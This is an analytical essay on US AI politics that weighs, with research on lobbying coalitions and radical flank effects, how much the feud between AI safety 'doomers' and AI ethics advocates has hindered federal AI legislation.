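A Gallup poll of more than 3,100 adults found that 97% of Americans support regulating AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). A senator can't tell from this which bill to vote for, because the people who answered yes could include a father who wants chatbots to check children's ages, a programmer who wants a ban on superintelligence, and a company executive who wants a weak federal law to replace strict state ones. They could also answer yes without considering what they would give up for regulation.

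Opposition to data centres is less widespread but more specific. In another Gallup poll, which the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November 2026 voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Those voters were deciding on a concrete proposal, and their decision didn't need a committee's approval.

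The feud may somewhat hinder federal AI law, because advocates normally turn a general wish for rules into a specific demand, and the two camps have brought Congress different demands. But other people can make specific demands too. *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the attorneys general of about two dozen states, citing the attack on Hugging Face, asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation", including federal oversight of safety tests. Congress did not act on that request either.

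### Would a coalition have done better?

Arnold and Toner wrote that "unlikely allies can wield outsize influence in Washington", and research on lobbying partly supports them.

The most relevant study is *Prioritized Interests* (2020), in which the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz examined which bills congressional committees choose to consider, since they discard most of them. He collected organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Having a large number of similar supporters did not help in the same way, and neither did having supporters who gave a lot to campaigns. Lorenz argues that committee chairmen don't want to waste time on a bill that will fail later, and that support from unlike groups is a sign that it won't.

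The causation could also run the other way, since groups may prefer to join a bill that already looks likely to advance. And a bill that gets committee consideration may still never become law. But the pattern fits the bills of 2023 and 2024 well, because the licensing frameworks never became bills with a wide range of organisations behind them.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and found that the benefit of a diverse coalition depends on how much lobbying an issue attracts. On heavily lobbied issues, more diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get what they wanted. On issues with little lobbying, they did worse than coalitions of similar groups, perhaps because it takes effort to keep unlike partners together. AI still attracted fairly little lobbying in Washington in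 2022, when just over 300 clients reported lobbying on it. Tanglis and O'Grady counted more than 1,000 in 2025, so an alliance between doomers and ethicists should be more useful now than when the feud began.

But a coalition of doomers and ethicists might not be diverse enough to get this benefit. Junk's example of strange bedfellows is a business association working with a charity. MIRI and the AI Now Institute disagree about most things, but a committee chairman may just see two nonprofits that want to restrain the same companies. Unions, churches and parents' groups would add more variety, and the doomers have been recruiting them without the ethicists. Anthropic would add the most, since it could show that a major developer can tolerate the rule, but it is also the partner ethicists would be least willing to accept.

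Groups with little money seem to gain the most from such alliances. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, studied advocates for the poor in the years before the welfare reform of 1996 and argued that they made up for their lack of resources by working with very different partners. For example, feminist and anti-abortion groups opposed a rule denying extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. Feminists thought the rule punished women, and anti-abortion groups feared it would encourage abortions. Congress left the choice to the states, which gave the alliance part of what it wanted. But the law still ended the federal guarantee of aid to poor families, which many of the same advocates had tried to protect.

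Alliances may also matter after Congress passes a law, when agencies write the detailed rules. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisations, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan. If that holds for AI, an alliance between a civil-rights group and a computer security laboratory would influence a regulator more than one between Sanders and Bannon.

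The camps could work together despite their different party ties. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that interest groups align with one party in elections but not in debates over bills, according to The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009). The Leadership Conference, for example, could support Democrats in an election and later sign a letter with a Republican-leaning safety group.

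### What does the record show?

The camps' shared victory in July 2025 over the proposed ban on state AI laws is the best evidence that they can be effective on the same side. But they were defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and his colleagues found is easier than changing it. The camps only had to keep the ban's supporters from winning a majority in the Senate.

Efforts to pass a new law have gone much less well. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill after the joint letters and extinction warnings of September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). None of the September demands had become law by early December.

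The doomers couldn't get a law through in three months, even with consumer groups, unions and widespread public alarm on their side. Their failure doesn't show how a united front would have done, because the ethicists' best-known groups never joined the doomers' letter. Few important laws pass that quickly, and an election took up most of the autumn.

The states provide a better test because the same camps were quarrelling there too. Colorado still passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, the ethicists' subject, and California passed one on frontier developers' safety plans, the doomers' subject. Neither camp had to settle its quarrel with the other to get its law. Most of the difference between these states and Washington must therefore come from something else, such as one party holding both the legislature and the governor's office in each state.

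The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. According to Hashim, both communities supported it and industry lobbied heavily against it. So neither the feud nor the lobbying was enough to stop a law where political institutions favoured one. But the feud may have been milder in the EU, and European companies had less to lose.

### Can division help?

Keeping the camps apart may have some advantages. The doomers can talk to Republican offices about China, and the ethicists can talk to Democratic ones about civil rights. If they merged, a Republican senator who likes export controls might have to explain why he was working with people who want to revive disparate-impact cases. Two separate campaigns could reach more offices than one, but they could do so without attacking each other.

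Another possibility is that the more extreme campaigners make the moderate ones look reasonable, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil-rights organisations received more outside money in the 1960s as militant ones became prominent. Sanders's proposed ban, with its 20-year prison terms, might similarly make an annual safety audit look mild.

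Experiments offer little support for the idea that a radical demand makes other groups look moderate. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, about animal rights and climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. Sanders and most doomers make a radical demand by ordinary means, such as bills, letters and speeches, so there is little reason to expect them to make anyone else look moderate. But the experiments measured public opinion, and a senator bargaining over a bill may react differently.

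### How much blame does each mechanism deserve?

These grades are judgements, because nobody can observe what Washington would have done over the past four years without the feud. The last column lists evidence that would justify a higher grade.

| How the feud could stop a law | Share of the blame | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting demands confuse staff | Small | Aides who shelved a draft because the experts disagreed |
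| The camps compete for committee time | Very small | One camp's bills advancing while the other's lose their hearings |
| Each camp discredits the other's experts | Small, probably larger among Democrats | An office that stopped consulting one camp after the other's attacks |
| Companies borrow one camp's arguments | Small | A sponsor who dropped a bill after hearing an argument like Clegg's |
| The camps give up a broad coalition | Moderate in 2023–24, small in 2025–26 | A bill that failed in committee for lack of varied support |

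The lack of a coalition between doomers and ethicists explains less of Washington's inaction after 2024 because of Trump. A broader alliance might have got a licensing bill through a committee when Biden was president, though the House would probably still have stopped it. In 2025 and 2026 it would also have needed Trump's signature or 20 Republican senators to help override his veto.

That grade could rise again in 2027. Lorenz found that committees paid more attention to diverse support when control of the government was split between the parties, a point he develops in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Democrats take over Congress in January with Trump still in office, and their committee chairs will need some way to tell which AI bills could attract Republican votes. Industry groups are already making requests. Two days after the election, Chamber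 of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).
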